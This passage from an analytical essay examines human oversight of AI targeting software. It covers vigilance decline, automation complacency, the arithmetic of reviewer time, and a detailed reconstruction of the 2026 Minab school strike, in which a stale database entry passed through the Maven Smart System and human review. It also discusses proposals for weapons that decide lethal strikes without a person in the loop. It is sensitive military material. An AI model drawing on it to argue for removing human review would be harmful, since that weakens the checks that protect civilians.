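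The 2026 analysis found that dividing the task between the person and the AI was associated with better results, although the studies that did so may have differed in other ways. On a warship, for example, software might track every aircraft and check its route against airline schedules, while an officer judges what an unexplained turn means. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments had assigned separate parts in advance, too few to show a clear benefit.

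The two analyses had different results for explanations. In the 2024 analysis, showing people the AI's reasons or its confidence made no significant difference, but in the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with a larger improvement over people working alone. Generative AI may give more useful explanations than older systems did, but the analysis cannot establish that.

These averages cover many civilian tasks and do not predict how a particular weapon crew will perform. If the law or a standing order requires a person to approve each strike, the commander is not allowed to use the AI alone, so the comparison with AI alone is irrelevant. The relevant comparison is between that person's performance with and without the software, and across these civilian tasks people performed better with it on average.

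### Supervising a system that rarely fails

The West Point test took a median of 12 minutes, but a military reviewer may work a shift of many hours. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied radar operators in the 1940s and found that people watching for rare signals detect fewer of them as time passes. According to *Underload on the Road*, most of this decline happens in the first 15 minutes. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study in which detection fell by 15 per cent during half an hour of monotonous work.

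Reliable automation adds to the problem because it leaves the supervisor little to do. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes evidence that both experts and beginners are more likely to monitor a system poorly when it is highly reliable. In one experiment, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand. Boredom does not fully explain this, since *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* reports that people's minds wandered regardless of how reliable the automation was.

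As software becomes more accurate, a reviewer can start to accept a larger share of its wrong answers. Suppose the software improves from 90 to 99 per cent accuracy, and the reviewer relaxes and accepts 50 per cent of its wrong answers instead of 20. In every 1,000 cases, the software's mistakes that get through fall from 20 to 5, so the better software is still an improvement. But the reviewer now corrects only five mistakes, and will do more harm than good by rejecting more than five of the 990 right answers.

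Working with a flawed system can also change how people judge without it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes an experiment in which people classified images with help from a biased AI and kept making the same kind of error after the help ended. A reviewer who has spent months with one targeting system may therefore be a poor independent check on it, even when fully alert.

Planting wrong recommendations among the real ones might help keep reviewers alert. If software makes one mistake in 1,000 cases and a reviewer handles 50 cases a day, a real mistake appears about once in 20 working days. Two planted mistakes a day would give the reviewer 40 more to find in that time. The share of these that the reviewer accepted would also be a direct estimate of a, so accepting 8 of the 40 would give an estimate of 20 per cent. The method works only if the planted mistakes are as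 hard to recognise as real mistakes, and someone must make sure nobody acts on a planted target.

Reviewers could also record their own answer before they see the machine's, as the West Point cadets did. This would show how often the two answers differ and which is usually right. But it takes longer, and a reviewer with hundreds of cases waiting may not have the time.

### The chocolate factory

Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, the Army War College professors who doubt that human intuition is superior, argue that reviewers will run out of time in any intense war. Hill and Gerras (2026) begin *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* with an episode of the television comedy *I Love Lucy*. Lucy and her friend Ethel have to wrap every chocolate that passes on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, they hide the unwrapped chocolates in their mouths and clothes. Their supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates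 and orders the belt to go faster. (The essay carries a 2026 date but must be older, because the final part of the series, which refers back to it, appeared in September 2024.)

The argument is that more sensors, more unmanned weapons and more connections between them will require more decisions, and faster ones. People cannot keep up, so recommendations will queue and go out of date. The people handling them will then find unofficial ways to clear the queue.

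Hill and Gerras expect three of these shortcuts. An officer may bundle decisions, approving 50 strikes as one package without looking at each target. Reviewers may accept recommendations without checking them properly. They may also change the system's settings without permission, for example by hiding details or letting the software handle more cases alone. In each case the military would still claim to have a human in the loop, but the machine would be making the decisions.

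In the review condition, a reviewer who accepts everything has an a of 1 and an r of 0, so accuracy does not change. The approval adds delay and gives the impression that someone has checked. Commanders may then rely on the system more than they should, like the supervisor who speeds up the belt.

Hill and Gerras (2024) go further in the last part of the series and quote Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." They want the United States to develop weapons that can make lethal decisions alone, and to test them against the best human experts in simulated battles.

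Their evidence for the shortcuts is thin. It includes quotations from Israeli intelligence officers who used Lavender, software that Israel reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target, and another said 36,000 more were waiting. Kahn and colleagues write that the early reports that reviewers had only seconds were probably wrong, and that the way Israel used Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the commanders' rules were a larger problem than individual reviewers' shortcuts.

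The argument is most convincing for missile defence, where the attacker decides when to fire and crews, like the Patriot crew in Kuwait, may have only about a minute to decide. It is weaker for a strike on a building that will still be there tomorrow, because the side planning it can wait. Faster software can even give a reviewer more time if it finds the target earlier.

### Setting limits beforehand

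A commander can also exercise judgement before the fighting starts. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) object to the common demand for "meaningful human control" because they think it assumes detailed supervision of simple machines. They propose borrowing from mission command, in which a commander states an operation's purpose, the result wanted and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to achieve that result.

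For a weapon, this could mean authorising attacks only on radar vehicles, inside a marked area, for 30 minutes, and on no more than five targets. The machine could then act at full speed within those limits. A person would have hours to set them and could ask lawyers and intelligence staff for advice. This would remove the queue that Hill and Gerras describe.

Human subordinates, however, can notice when an order no longer makes sense. A lieutenant told to attack radar vehicles might hold fire after finding refugees camped around one. Software would hold fire only if its designers had prepared for that situation and its sensors could detect the people. Hepworth and colleagues themselves regard many principles of mission command as only partly applicable to machines. Limits set in advance are therefore safest where the situation is unlikely to change before they expire, such as a short engagement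 in an empty stretch of sea.

### How many minutes each case gets

Where time allows, an army can slow down and review each case properly. Annett and Giordano (2026) warn in *Losing the Loop* that a faster tempo leaves operators less time to reflect on what they see, which the software has already filtered and ranked. They call for commanders to keep checking AI-supported decisions against conditions on the ground as well as the system's own data. They accept that these checks will use up some of the time the software saves, and expect commanders to be tempted to skip them.

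Simple arithmetic shows whether a headquarters has left enough time:

minutes per case = reviewers × hours × 60 / number of cases

As an illustration, ten reviewers who each work eight hours a day have 4,800 minutes between them. With 40 targets a day, they can spend two hours on each. With 400 targets, they have 12 minutes for each, and with 4,000, 72 seconds. If two people must review every target, these times halve. Breaks, meetings and computer failures reduce them further.

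A commander can also start with the time a proper review takes. If it takes 30 minutes to look at recent images, check a list of protected sites and ask an analyst about anything doubtful, the same ten people can review 160 targets in an eight-hour day. To approve 400 a day, the headquarters needs 25 reviewers. If it has only ten, it must approve fewer targets or accept less thorough reviews. One person spending 20 seconds on each target could clear a list of 36,000 in 200 hours, while ten people spending 30 minutes on each would need 225 eight-hour days.

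Software that produces targets faster makes this problem worse unless the headquarters adds reviewers, but part of its appeal is that it needs fewer staff. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in an American corps used the Maven system to match the work of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

A daily average can also overstate how much time reviewers have for each target during the busiest hours. If 200 of the 400 targets arrive within two hours, ten reviewers have six minutes for each, even though the daily average is 12. They may have spare time later in the day, but that does not help with targets that have already moved.

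A headquarters can save time for the hardest cases by sorting the targets by difficulty first. If 300 of the 400 targets are isolated military vehicles that need four minutes each, reviewers have 36 minutes for each of the other 100. But if the same software does the sorting, a school that it has mistaken for a barracks may end up among the easy cases. Reviewers would need to examine a random sample of those cases as thoroughly as the hard ones. Examining 15 of the 300 for 36 minutes instead of four would take eight more hours.

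A longer review also needs new information to be useful, as the hours of watching at Uruzgan showed. Looking for half an hour at the same image the software used may do little more than make the reviewer comfortable with the software's answer. A five-minute review may be enough if the reviewer phones someone who knows what the building is.

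## The Minab school strike of 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), and an American targeting database still listed the building as military. The missiles hit where the planners had aimed them. The error had been in the database for years, whereas in Uruzgan and Kabul the crews misread people they were watching.

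The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump at first blamed Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper heads U.S. Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign. In May he went no further than telling Congress that the Pentagon's inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). The inquiry's report is unpublished, so most of what outsiders know about decisions inside the military comes from officials who spoke anonymously. The changes at the site are much better established, because commercial satellites photographed them.

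### The death toll

Published death tolls differ, partly because early Iranian totals were higher than later ones. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported an Iranian figure of at least 175 dead. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) gives the authorities' total as 168. It also cites the Iranian judiciary's news agency, which said at least 110 schoolchildren had died, although its breakdown of 66 boys and 54 girls adds up to 120.

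In April the prosecutor in Minab gave a lower total of 156. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) lists the dead as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. Shalev reports that independent investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children. The two itemised counts are close, so the toll was most likely a little over 150, including 120 to 123 children. The older number is still repeated, sometimes incorrectly. In July, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) gave 168 as the number of children alone, citing Iranian state media.

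### A base that became a school

The New York Times' analysis of satellite images shows that a fence went up between the building and the base between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building disappeared, and three public entrances opened. A sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, which carries a Bloomberg investigation from September, dates the completed walls to 2017 and describes a 2018 image with a football pitch and markings for play and assembly. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), citing a Reuters investigation, notes that the school also had a website and was active on social media.

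An attentive analyst could have suspected from the 2018 image alone that this was a school. But someone who had already read "IRGC facility" might have taken the football pitch for an exercise yard, since soldiers play football too. Checking the website would have shown within minutes that it was a school.

Software that compares images could also have found the change. It lines up two pictures of the same place, filters out differences caused by light and season, and marks the rest. It would probably have marked the new wall and entrances, though it could not have shown what they were for.

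The choice of earlier picture matters when software checks a site for changes. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) cites a New York Times report that targeting officials were using imagery last updated seven years earlier. If so, their picture dated from about 2019, when the walls and the pitch were already there. Software comparing it with a 2026 picture might have found almost nothing new. Detecting the change would have required the image originally used to classify the site, taken before the fence was built.

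The same date casts doubt on old imagery as the explanation for the mistake. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that the seven-year-old imagery "did not show the school", which is hard to reconcile with the 2018 picture. Either the officials' image was older than reported, or it showed the school and nobody recognised it.

### The note from 2019

At least one analyst noticed that something had changed. According to unnamed people quoted in the June article, the analyst recorded the changes in 2019 in a digital tool that was not linked to the official targeting database. Others reviewed the same building several times in later years, but none of them updated the database either.

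That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often has to be updated by hand. Its more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2020 that MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies", yet the Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026 still treats it as authoritative. MIDB also holds the no-strike lists, which are meant to protect places such as schools, so one wrong entry could both keep the building among the possible targets and leave it off the no-strike list.

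Passing on the warning required little from either a person or a machine, because the analyst had already done the difficult part. A link between the two systems, or a rule that somebody must answer every such remark, could have gotten the warning to Centcom. CNN's sources, as relayed by The New Arab, also mention a surveillance tool that detected the changes but whose findings didn't reach the database. It is unclear whether they meant the analyst's note or a second missed warning.

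Keeping such records current takes a lot of work. In 2017, when relations with North Korea deteriorated, American intelligence staff set out to update several thousand old targets there, and the critical ones alone took more than a year. Iran's navy was a low priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplied the Minab data. Officials told The New York Times that the agency had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea.

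### A thousand targets in a day

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming attack had shortened the time to finalise the target list. The New Indian Express, summarising their account, adds that staff had only days to assess and approve the targets after negotiations with Iran collapsed.

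Haste is a weaker explanation than it first appears. If checking a target against a recent image, a map and the web takes half an hour, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or three eight-hour days for 21 people. The DIA and the agency that supplies satellite imagery have dozens or even hundreds of analysts working with the military commands. Those analysts had other urgent work, and some targets would have taken much longer than half an hour. But because buildings don't move, anyone could have checked this one in the years before the war.

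The military also had procedures for catching such mistakes. When the DIA's data are old, intelligence officers are expected to verify the target with newer imagery. Commanders can also order target vetting, an optional further review of new images and of any disagreement about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping vetting before the first day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Centcom did review targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether it ordered vetting. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

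Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes one more check. Former officers told him that people normally look over the targets in the last day or two before a strike and send anything odd for computer analysis, which compares images pixel by pixel. The software's main advantage is that it can detect changes people miss, but it can't do that if a person must notice something odd first. Running the comparison on every target first and giving people the results would have made more sense.

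### The Maven Smart System

Much of the planning went through the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. The system grew out of Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for applying AI to intelligence. It combines more than 150 sources of data, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, in one display. It can suggest and rank targets, recommend weapons and assemble a plan for a strike. In March the Pentagon made it a "program of record", a status that brings lasting funding. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) cites Reuters for the claim that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

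Maven also uses language models, including Anthropic's Claude, but accounts of their role differ. Albergotti says Claude scans and summarises documents. Military Times says it ranks targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike, while The New York Times reports that it does not directly create targets. No published evidence shows what a language model did with the Minab entry, if anything. A legal justification drafted from that entry would have described the site as a naval facility.

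In March, outsiders could not tell whether Maven had handled this target. *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, from the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, noted that the attack had not necessarily involved Maven's Claude-powered functions. By September, people involved in the inquiry were saying that staff had entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and that Maven had listed it as a recommended target for the first day. Work on target lists that used to take hours took several minutes.

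Military Times reports that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, but that figure has little bearing on Minab, because nobody has reported that image recognition mistook the school for a base. Maven passed on the classification from the database.

Human review came after Maven. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders have traditionally all had a part in approving a target, and The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the site's military classification stayed high at every stage. If four reviewers each consult a different source and each independently has an even chance of missing the school, all four will miss it only one time in 16. If they all rely on the same incorrect database entry, all four will miss it every time.

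### The missing civilian-harm review

Specialists in civilian harm might have brought in a fresh source of information. They map the people and buildings around a target, estimate who will be there and look for ways to attack that are less dangerous to civilians. The Pentagon had expanded these teams after the Kabul strike of 2021. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, it cut them by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, and Centcom's team shrank from ten to one.

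No member of the team reviewed the Minab site. Officials involved in the inquiry blamed the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews had become routine, though they were not compulsory.

Whether it would have saved the school is uncertain. At half an hour per target, one person would have needed more than 12 working weeks to review 1,000 targets. The old team of ten could have reviewed them in a little over six working days, and would have reached the school sooner if it had started with buildings in towns. Mapping the surroundings would at least have involved looking for schools. A specialist might also have asked about the timing, since the missiles struck on a Saturday morning, when Iranian schools are open. An attack at night would have spared the children even if the building had still been wrongly labelled, though the planners might have lost the element of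 surprise.

### Who or what was to blame

The main accounts come from different people, and nearly all of them are anonymous.

| When | Who was speaking | What they blamed |
|---|---|---|
| March | Unnamed officials and others briefed on the early inquiry (The New York Times) | Old data that nobody had checked; new technology was unlikely to be the cause |
| March | Former officers and people familiar with parts of the campaign (Albergotti) | Analysts who missed the school or did not record it |
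| July | Three unnamed sources of CNN (The New Arab) | Officials who bypassed alerts about old intelligence |
| September | Unnamed officials involved in the inquiry (Los Angeles Times) | Old intelligence, haste, staff cuts and overreliance on AI |
| September | A Palantir spokesperson (Los Angeles Times) | Not Palantir, which "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" |

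The accounts from March and September conflict less than the headlines suggest. In March the main question was whether AI had picked out the school by mistake, and the answer still seems to be no. In September officials said that some Centcom staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, so when it flagged nothing they took the entry to be sound, which is a form of automation bias. It is not clear why they expected this of Maven. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said the government was responsible for the quality of the data, but that users often understand a tool differently from how its contract describes it.

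Palantir's statement is probably accurate about its contract, though the company has an obvious interest in making it. It does not address the officials' point, because software can work as specified while its users believe it does more. The officials may also be biased, because blaming reliance on a product is easier than blaming colleagues. Still, they had seen the inquiry's evidence, so they are better placed to judge than Albergotti's former officers.

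CNN's sources said the Pentagon's target-development platform repeatedly alerted users to verify old intelligence again, and that officials ignored the alerts for "expediency". If that platform was Maven, the software did flag stale information and people dismissed it, which is almost the opposite of what the officials told Bloomberg. If it was a separate tool, staff may have ignored its alerts while trusting Maven to warn them. The published accounts do not make clear which it was.

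An alert based only on age would also have been easy to ignore. If most entries on a list are old, most carry the alert, and it doesn't help anyone choose which to check. An alert for an old entry whose site has since gained a wall and three entrances would be much rarer.

Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made this mistake, because it can take in far more information than people can. This is plausible for a system told to compare old and new images or search the web, but the school stayed on the target list even though the military had Maven.

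The same failure has happened without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA supplied wrong targeting data based partly on old maps. Military planners assumed that the agency had verified the building. According to the New York Times, George Tenet, then the agency's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff were "spread thin".

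There is also little evidence on whether Maven made strikes safer in general. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, November 2026) examined early use of Project Maven in Somalia and reported that civilian harm rose, with no sign that the AI had reduced it. This does not prove that the software caused the rise, since the number and type of strikes may also have changed.

### The UN mission's findings

In conclusions published on 17 September, a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the experts concluded the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the base next door.

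Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, summarises this as a finding that the United States "intentionally targeted a school building". The passage quoted in The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report, accuses the United States of recklessness, meaning that it knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and went ahead. Anzalone's wording is therefore easy to misread as a claim that the planners knew the building was a school.

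The accusation depends on whether people were aware of a serious risk. That is harder to show if everyone was as confident in the classification as The New Indian Express describes, and easier if officials dismissed alerts that their intelligence was out of date. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had made a more modest claim in March, that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. That could be true even if nobody suspected the intelligence was outdated.

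The mission had to work without American help, and Shalev reports that it wrote to Washington three times without a reply. According to Reuters, the mission said the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. American officials gave a different account, in which the building was on the list as an IRGC facility, though the two accounts could both be true. The White House and the State Department dismissed the mission's report, which is not legally binding.

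### What has changed

Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of another Bloomberg report from September. The system can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Centcom also uses more public information and has tightened its procedures for updating old targets before a strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new checks had already caught some anomalies, but gave no numbers.

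These changes address the right problem, and the work they create looks manageable. Suppose that five of 1,000 planned targets have the wrong label, and that the software flags four of them along with 5 per cent of the correct ones. At half an hour each, investigating the roughly 54 flagged targets would take 27 hours, compared with 500 hours for all 1,000. Only about one flag in 13 would be a real mistake, so reviewers would have to resist dismissing them. The fifth wrong target would go unflagged, and staff would have more reason than before to assume that an unflagged target is correctly labelled. Spot checks of unflagged targets would show how often the software misses a wrong label.

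Maven cannot correct the official database, the MIDB. If Maven flags a school and nobody changes the MIDB entry, another headquarters may later receive the same wrong label. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself.

The Pentagon does not seem to have released its report on the strike. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times in October, said that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, although the inquiry had been nearly complete for months. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, and a Senate draft also calls for its release. The report could show whether Centcom ordered the optional vetting, and which system's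 alerts its staff are said to have bypassed.
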